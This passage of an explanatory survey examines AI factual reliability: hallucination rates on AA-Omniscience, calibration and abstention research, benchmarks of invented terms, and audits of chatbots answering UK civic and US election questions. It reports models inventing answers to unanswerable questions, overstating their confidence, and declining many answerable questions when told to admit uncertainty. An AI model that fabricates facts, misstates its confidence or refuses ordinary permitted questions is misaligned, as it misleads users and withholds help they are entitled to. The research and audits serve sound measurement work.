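$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{A-N}{1-A}=\frac{0.12}{0.21}\approx 57\%$$

The middle formula treats the remaining 9% of responses as abstentions, although some may be partial answers. If all of them were partial answers, the result would be 12%, so this simplification has little effect. Rounding matters more for the last formula. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

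For a person who has an answer from Fable 5.2 to a question of this difficulty, the relevant figure is 13%. The 57% measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Journalists easily confuse the two. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, for example, defines the hallucination rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts. By that definition, the rate would be 100% for every model.

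The score reflects a service more than a single model, because the tested version of Fable 5.2 can route a question to a fallback model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions for the earlier Claude Fable 5.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only about 4%, but it is well behind on knowledge. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can be at most 64 and its accuracy at most about 65%. At 65% accuracy, it would answer 65 of every 100 questions correctly and one or two wrongly, and leave about 33 without a full answer. About 2% of its answers would then be wrong. At 40% accuracy, about 6% of its answers would be wrong, which is still less than half of Fable 5.2's share.

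Which model is the better source depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 scores $79 - 3\times 12 = 43$ points per 100 questions, and Carbon scores higher if its accuracy is above about 49%. For someone settling a bet in a pub, the penalty of 1 in the net score is probably too harsh, and Fable 5.2 is clearly the better choice. A nurse checking a dose would be better off with a model that declines a third of the time.

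A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model a good source of facts. On the August 2026 leaderboard for the original questions from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Even the best model at the time answered only 65% of those questions correctly, so a model as small as MiniCPM5-1B almost certainly kept its rate low by declining to answer nearly all of them.

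### What has changed since November 2025

The table converts published scores for six models into the same measures. It leaves out partial answers, and the calculated figures may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Error share of answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | −6 | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | −10 | 56% | 81% |
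| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 5 | 46% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 43 | 25% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 43 | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 13% | 57% |

The first three rows are from the launch in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. It declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but it got so many fewer questions right that the answers it gave were no more likely to be correct.

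On the same questions, Fable 5 reached 43 within a year, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5, correct answers rose by 29 points and wrong ones fell by 9, while the share of questions without a full answer dropped from about 33% to 13%. The share of answers that were wrong nearly halved. The hallucination rate still rose, because Fable 5 failed to answer fewer questions correctly but gave a wrong answer to a larger share of them. Someone who looked only at the hallucination rate would have concluded that the leading models were becoming less reliable.

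A model that knows more doesn't always give readers more reliable answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. This means 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level.

Fable 5.2's score of 67 isn't strictly comparable with these, but the new questions lowered most models' scores, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the jump from 43. Google's models have changed most in how readily they decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% when it took the lead in late 2025, according to The Decoder, compared with about 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the newer questions. The same company can evidently produce models that rarely decline and models that readily do.

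Overall scores also hide differences between subjects. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its score in their own field.

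That is sound advice for the six broad domains, which have about 500 questions each on average in version 1.1. The 42 topics have too few questions for it. They average about 71 each, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. Artificial Analysis colours its domain chart relative to the best and worst model in each domain, so the chart shows which model is strongest in law but not whether models make more mistakes in law than in medicine.

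### Getting it right every time

AA-Omniscience puts each question to a model once, but users may reword a question or ask it again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this affects models' answers, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

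The questions form 136 families of four. The members of a family need the same skill and differ in such details as names, order or layout. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, put each question to 18 models six times, without search or other tools. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each question, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answered version $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, the family's score is

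$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

This standard is strict, because one error in the 24 attempts cuts the family's score from 1 to $5/15$, or one third. The best five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Errors cluster on particular questions, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets the same question right 16 times in a row much more often than the roughly 60% expected if errors were random. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single tries. Over four tries, it was right at least once on 97.9% of questions and all four times on 97.5%. When it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong every time, so asking it again would catch almost none of its mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it failed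 only sometimes.

Asking a different model may not help either. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, and failed the other three versions a total of 11 times.

These results are better evidence about consistency than about factual knowledge. More than half of the questions come with an image, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 12 of the 544 questions test whether a model notices that something never happened or doesn't exist. On families without images, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% by the strict standard. Still, the pattern matches what Calderon and colleagues found for facts from Wikipedia, where a model could answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

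Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it, so the best models' error rate of 2% to 4% is probably higher than their rate on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers, working without tools and with one attempt each, got 91% of the original questions that were tested right. One question from the larger pool of candidates was about an event that never happened, and three of four volunteers answered it with the name of a real treaty.

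### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores rest on the assumption that the reference answers are right. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that this assumption can be weak when the model is very good. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and each ends in a number or other definite result that is hard to guess.

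The models worked as agents that could write and run programs and, in one version of the test, search the web. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search and 46 without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the research literature that the questions don't supply, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of that literature.

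At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues reviewed these cases with the specialists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved it either, and the researchers say its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

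Each agent ran only once, and a score of 98% on 50 problems is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%. The problems are also calculations, which a model can work out, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably it answers questions about arbitrary facts that it can only remember. But the result is strong evidence that answer keys can be unreliable, because leading specialists wrote these keys for their own problems and several were still wrong.

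Large collections of hard questions also contain wrong reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a widely used test of 2,500 questions from many academic fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that reviewers who closely checked 99 of its physics questions found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that made no mistakes would score about 84% on those questions. The test's makers have since worked with researchers to produce a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond.

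Selecting hard questions makes the problem worse, because a question with a wrong key looks just like a hard one. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and that the models used for screening correctly answer 80% of the others. The test's makers drop every question where the models' answer matches the key. That leaves 196 questions with a correct key and all 20 with a wrong one, which raises the share of wrong keys from 2% to 9%. Kelly and colleagues checked for this and similar faults before finishing their test. Of 251 families that had passed the check with human volunteers, they dropped 115 because of ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer, a grading problem or a variant that had changed the task.

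Mistakes in a test's answer key matter more when models get fewer questions wrong. If 3% of the answers in AA-Omniscience's key were wrong, they would account for a small part of the 49% of GPT-5's responses that were marked wrong, but they could account for a quarter of the 12% for Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis hasn't published an error rate for its key, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the responses in that 12% were actually wrong.

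### From test questions to everyday ones

The larger problem for a user is that the questions are chosen to be difficult. The launch announcement for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) opens with the finding that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The condition that this holds for difficult questions appears only further down. For a person who asks these models for the capital of Portugal or the boiling point of ethanol, the risk of a wrong answer is far below 50%.

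Error rates depend heavily on which questions a test includes. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer, and most models' scores fell. Adding many easy questions, such as ones about capital cities, would raise them. The choice of questions is a large part of why published error rates differ so widely, and it makes the scores much better for comparing models than for predicting how often a given user will be misled. Even the comparison is skewed, since the questions are all in English and many draw on American and British sources.

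A user can't estimate how often a model will answer their questions wrongly from a benchmark score unless they know how many of those questions are as hard as the ones in the test. Suppose that 5% of someone's questions are that hard and that Fable 5.2 gets 0.5% of the easier ones wrong. Since it gets 13% of the hard ones wrong, about 1.1% of its answers would be wrong overall, and more than half of the errors would be on hard questions. If a fifth of the questions were that hard, as they might be for a lawyer or a pharmacist, about 3% of the answers would be wrong.

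## Tests of whether models know when they are wrong

If 3% of the answers a pharmacist gets from a model are wrong and she can tell which answers are doubtful, she can check only those. Otherwise she has to check every answer or accept the errors. Researchers therefore test how closely a model's confidence in an answer tracks whether the answer is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 70 right. Let $p_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To find the calibration error, researchers sort the $n$ answers into bins $B_b$ of similar confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence $\bar p_b$ with its share of right answers $\bar y_b$:

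$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|$$

All 100 answers fall into one bin, so the calibration error is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square version, which gives large gaps more weight.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (p_i-y_i)^2 = 0.7\,(0.1)^2+0.3\,(0.9)^2=0.25$$

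Lower is better for both measures. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The expected score is lowest when $p=q$, so a model can't improve it by overstating or understating its confidence. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, 0.04 in the example. The second term, 0.21, would remain even with perfect calibration.

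Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1. In the example, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

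Here are four models that each get 70 of 100 answers right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60, 80% on the same 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its user knows only that about 30 answers are wrong, not which ones. With the third model, someone who checks only the 40 doubtful answers catches 24 of the 30 errors. The fourth model is overconfident, but its user can catch just as many errors by checking the answers marked 80%. Anyone with enough checked answers can also work out that the answers this model marks 80% are right about 40% of the time. Calibration can often be repaired afterwards by relabelling answers in this way, but relabelling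 cannot separate answers that all have the same number.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a better Brier score doesn't by itself show better calibration. The score also improves when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, or when a model that is usually right gets more answers right, because either change shrinks the score's $q(1-q)$ term.

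### Word probabilities

The most direct source of a confidence signal is the set of probabilities from which the model picks its words. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the $m$ words of an answer:

$$s=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m \log p(w_t\mid \text{question},w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

On short trivia questions, the AUROC of this score ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across six small open models. The score can't flag a wrong answer to which the model gives a high probability. In an analysis of what the score missed, the models gave such answers to 36% of all questions.

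In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied a variant in which they showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability the model gave to "True". Models could be well calibrated if the question was in the right format. Later training can damage this calibration, as it did in GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Terven and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, an open model, on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The raw probabilities had a Brier score of 0.314, worse than the 0.25 anyone gets by always saying 50%. A correction fitted on 500 other questions lowered the score to 0.189 but left the AUROC unchanged at 0.78. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the AUROC was only 0.65.

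Chat apps don't normally show users word probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could not get them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even through the companies' programming interfaces.

### Stated percentages

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions were calculations or spatial puzzles, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A program that guesses at random among the four options and always gives 25% as its confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

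Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The paper calls Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model, although it was underconfident on all four kinds of question. A model can be underconfident and still get a good Brier score because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, since it leads people to check answers too much rather than too little.

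Multiple-choice tests probably make models look better calibrated than they are in ordinary use. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave GPT-4o the SimpleQA questions with and without answer options. Without options, it got 35% right and had a calibration error of 0.45. With the right answer among four options, it got 73% right and the error fell to 0.04. GPT-4o is an old model, but people still rarely give a chatbot a set of options that includes the correct answer.

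Calibration on one task is also a poor guide to calibration on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values off pictures of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time, which looks like excellent calibration. Claude Fable 5 was right equally often but stated only 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint best in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. (Oddly, Gemini did much worse on one-step questions than on two-step ones, so something about the format may have tripped it up.)

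Sánchez also gave six leading models questions whose answers were in a folder of financial documents. With irrelevant files mixed in, the models were right 68% to 81% of the time, and according to Sánchez, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez works for a company developing the same kind of audit for defence work.

The widest recent gap between a model's predicted and actual success comes from mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model gave itself a 61.7% chance of success on average and resolved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while a flat forecast of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09. Resolving nine open conjectures is impressive, but even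 a model this strong can evidently be very bad at forecasting its success on research problems, which is a different skill from judging a recalled fact.

Older chatbots' estimates of their own scores did not become more accurate after a task either. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a 2025 study in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks. People tended to lower their estimates afterwards. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

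Stated percentages still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset, and 53% of its answers were wrong. Among the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong. This split corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, close to what word probabilities achieve in small models. An answer given with 60% confidence therefore deserves more suspicion than one given with 95%, even though answers stated at 90% may not be right 90% of the time.

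### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing often guesses differently the next time. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy, published in Nature in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, then

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

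If ten answers all name Paris, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. If five name Rome and five name Florence, the entropy is 1 bit. Without grouping answers by meaning, "Paris" and "the French capital" would count as a disagreement.

The two-answer consistency check by Kalai and colleagues works on the same principle. All such methods miss errors that the model repeats every time. Kelly and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on easy questions were of this kind.

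Unanswerable questions are harder still. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested semantic entropy on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions with ten small open models. Its AUROC averaged 0.53, barely above chance, but Farquhar and colleagues had designed the method to catch arbitrary wrong answers, so this test went beyond its intended use. Comparing the answers of different models worked better, with an AUROC of 0.67. A user can imitate the first method by asking the same question in several new chats, and the second by asking several chatbots, though few people will have the patience.

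### The internal switch between answering and declining

Developers can also look inside the network for signs of uncertainty. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that, for questions about people and things, the model declined to answer by default. Internal features that respond to familiar names switched this default off. That explains one kind of hallucination. If a scientist's name is familiar but the titles of their papers aren't, the name alone can trigger a made-up answer.

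Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that settle the matter. Just before a model writes its first word, every possible word has a score. They took the highest score $z$ of any word that could open an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that opens a refusal, such as "Unsure":

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{decline}}$$

The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the model went on to answer in 97.6% of cases. Some of the test questions had no known answer, and others came with a document from which the researchers had removed the necessary facts. $\Delta$ tended to be lower for these questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did detect that something was missing. But $\Delta$ was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the model answered them anyway.

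Each part of the network contributes to $\Delta$, so these contributions can be used to locate where the decision to answer or decline forms. In the typical model, about 5% of the parts mattered. Those that push towards answering are mostly in the earlier layers. Those that push towards declining are mainly in the last fifth of the network and are often too weak to outweigh the earlier contributions.

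Turning up the late parts cut unfounded answers from 30% to 20% but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 42%. A small program that read the parts' contributions separately reduced those refusals to 13%. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models themselves.

Removing the parts that push towards answering made the models answer more often, which doesn't quite fit a simple account of some parts pushing towards answering and others pushing against it. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it helps to explain why a model describes an event that never happened, but not why it gets a real person's birthday wrong.

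The table compares the signals. The last three rows can be compared directly because they come from the same questions. The other rows come from different tests.

| Signal | AUROC | Tested on | Can an ordinary user get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.73–0.86 | Trivia, six small models | No |
| Probability of "True" | 0.78 and 0.65 | TriviaQA and NQ-Open, one small model | No |
| Stated percentage | About 0.74 | Obscure facts, GPT-5 mini | Yes, by asking |
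| Semantic entropy | 0.42–0.60 | Partly unanswerable questions, ten small models | Roughly, by asking again |
| Agreement between models | 0.54–0.76 | Same questions | Roughly, by asking several chatbots |
| Internal activity | 0.81–0.91 | Same questions | No |

### Terms and events that don't exist

The wording of a question may also keep a model's doubt from showing in its answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, and kept only those that never occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They count a response as a hallucination unless it abstains, expresses doubt or openly offers a meaning as a guess.

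Six small open models wrongly said that nonexistent things existed in 16.2% of cases. When asked what these things meant, the models invented a meaning in 33.4% of cases. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, answered North Tarrytown, New York.

The gap is wider in some newer and larger models. Gemini 3.6 Flash said that 6% of the invented terms in one subset existed but gave meanings for 42%. Users therefore have reason to ask whether an unfamiliar term exists before asking what it means. Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings about twice as often as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (51% and 26%), so size alone didn't help.

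Some of the invented meanings are probably harmless. For example, a model that explains "levamisole dermatitis", one of the made-up terms, as a skin inflammation caused by the real drug levamisole has given the meaning most doctors would assume. The results matter more for what they suggest about rare real concepts. Models that often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline questions about rare real ones (a correlation of 0.78), so the test is a reasonable stand-in for obscure topics that have no answer key.

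A response that correctly declines to answer a question can still include errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses and found that 11 contained a false statement about something related.

### The cost of declining too often

A model could avoid all these inventions by declining to answer any question that looks unusual. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of people, places, works and other things drawn at random from the database Wikidata, each including three specified facts. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5 mini declined 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% and GPT-5 declined 10%.

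GPT-5 mini and GPT-oss-20B both declined half the questions, but the answers they gave to the rest were not equally reliable. When GPT-5 mini answered, 8% of its responses failed to match the subject at all, about the same as for GPT-5. For GPT-oss-20B the figure was 50%, so it declined the wrong questions, or at least too few of those it would get wrong.

The test can't show how many of the declined questions a model would have got right. Zong and colleagues measured this by asking for a best guess after every refusal. They first told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, as a careful user might. GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the PopQA questions. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%, but it also declined more than half of the questions it would have got right. Llama 3 8B declined almost every question.

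They then told the models that a right answer scored one point, a wrong answer minus one and declining 0.4. Answering therefore has the higher expected score when $q-(1-q)>0.4$, meaning the chance $q$ of being right is above 70%. The instructions also asked for a confidence figure and included a few principles about honesty and evidence. GPT-5 mini now answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers. Its error share was 36%, slightly worse than the 32% they got by dropping its least confident answers, although across three models the instructions did better on average. Telling a model to "say if you don't know" can make it far more cautious than the user intends.

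### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can try to train a model to be suitably cautious. Without using any correct answers, Asaria and colleagues trained models to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions on which their word probabilities were lowest and to keep their own answers to the rest. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 45% to 16%. Training guided by correct answers gave 15%, a difference too small to detect. The training taught the models no new facts, and it did not prevent the confident errors that word probabilities miss.

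Training for other goals can instead make models worse at abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it, on average across two pairs of models. Reasoning for longer when answering doesn't seem to be the cause. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than at its low one (0.141).

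Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, can reward good judgement about when to answer. Terven and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-14B. With a required confidence of $\tau$, a right answer scored $1-\tau$, a wrong answer scored $-\tau$, and abstaining scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded $\tau$.

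Before training, the model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. The best trained version answered 28%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. But a simple filter on the untrained model's "True" probability did about as well overall, and differences between training methods were too erratic to interpret. One obstacle is that the model produces eight responses to each question, and the training procedure counts each response's reward only relative to the others. If all eight responses attempt an answer, $\tau$ is subtracted equally from every reward and cancels out, so the model learns nothing about how heavily wrong answers are penalized.

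It worked better to leave the model unchanged and train a separate version to judge its answers. This version was trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, and raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. With it, the system answered 31% of the TriviaQA questions, compared with 20% for the simple filter, and the error share fell from 23% to 14.5%. The true error shares are probably lower, because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the key.

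The gain carried over only partly to the questions from Google. The judge still ranked answers better than the filter did, but its probabilities came from a correction fitted on trivia. The system answered fewer than one question in ten, and 43% of those answers were marked wrong, so under the scoring rule it would have scored higher by declining every question.

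## Audits of assistants that search the web

Most of the tests so far did not let models search the web, and they asked about things few people need to know. Ordinary users have assistants that can search, and they ask about practical matters such as a tax allowance or a polling place. Fact-checkers, journalists, nonprofits and companies therefore audit these assistants by asking everyday questions and comparing the answers with official rules or news reports. The failure rates they published in 2025 and 2026 range from about 14% to 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in how they chose the questions and what they counted as a failure.

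### The same questions every day

For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The fact-checkers marked the responses by hand on five criteria:

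- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across wordings
- civic responsibility: whether the answer is balanced and avoids spreading misinformation

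The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. Their most consequential failures were presenting old figures or policies as current. Several also gave a single answer to questions whose answers differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. NHS prescriptions, for instance, are free everywhere except England, where many patients pay, so an answer that gave the English charge for the whole UK would be wrong for a reader in Cardiff.

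Full Fact also found that the models attributed claims to sources unevenly and, in a handful of cases, were clearly inconsistent. One model abandoned a coherent answer. A trade report, Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, gives the number of models as five. Its headline is much harsher than the charity's verdict of "mixed".

If every question ran every day, each model gave 1,540 answers, but to only 22 questions. Each question is 4.5% of the set, so the results are a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs on British public life in general. They are much better evidence of how consistent its answers are. If a chatbot gives the right figure on 60 days out of 70, an auditor who asks once will probably record a correct answer, yet one user in seven gets the wrong figure. Search may add to this variation, because a search engine can return different pages from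 one day to the next. The Open Data Institute (ODI) also found extremely high variance and a long tail of errors when it tested models on questions about British public services.

### Voters' questions in the 2026 midterms

Election rules suit an audit because they are public and checkable but change often and differ between states. The Associated Press (2024) reported on a test in which election officials and AI experts rated more than half of chatbots' answers inaccurate. Auditors ran a much larger version of the test before the November 2026 midterms.

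The most detailed audit comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies online manipulation. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states in June 2026. They asked each question in English and Spanish with web search enabled, which produced 2,400 responses. For each state, 15 questions were ones a voter might ask, and five contained a false or disputed claim.

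The researchers first compiled a full answer to each voter question from official sources. They marked a response as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, lose a ballot or be turned away. In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete in English and 82% in Spanish. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61% in English and 38% in Spanish. It also gave the wrong date for Election Day twice.

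The models handled false claims much better, refuting them in 91% of English responses and affirming them in about 1%. Most of the claims were well-known controversies that journalists had already debunked at length, so the models had plenty of coverage to find. Five of the six models failed to refute a less thoroughly covered claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina.

A second nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had a consultancy test seven products with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample stated something outdated or inaccurate. She judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into going to the polls on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude was wrong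 or outdated in one in three voting answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product gave the same number of answers, the error rate for the other four (Perplexity and three from Google) averaged about 7%.

McQue (2026) reported these results for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test went through its API, the interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that its internal comparison had found Claude's API and web responses comparable. Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's handling of election questions. OpenAI objected to a separate NPR experiment, in which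 four of five chatbots first declined to recommend candidates and then listed some when pressed.

Claude's results in the two audits are similar, but they don't confirm each other because only the ISD figure includes incomplete answers. In the ISD test, 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers fell short, while Gardner reports one in three.

Voter guides are harder, because the assistant has to work out which races apply to an address. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots with addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name the address's congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. So about 41% of all guides named the right district and 11% named a wrong one. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode named the wrong district least often, but only because they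 usually named none.

### How search changes the errors

Search helps most with facts that a model never learned or that have changed since its training. In the ISD audit, only a third of the responses without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish. The models had probably not searched in those cases. Weaker models may skip the search more often, so the large gap between responses with and without citations may overstate the benefit of searching itself.

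The web also has many outdated pages. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file have a few days after the election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash said the limit was five business days, which had been the rule before a temporary change in the law. In 2026 the limit was five calendar days, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November, but a voter relying on the old rule would have expected it to be Tuesday 10 November. In Pennsylvania, every model said in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

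No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions fully right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio the scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available and some models used it much better. Better models may therefore fix much of the problem in Ohio, but fixing it in Arizona probably requires better web pages.

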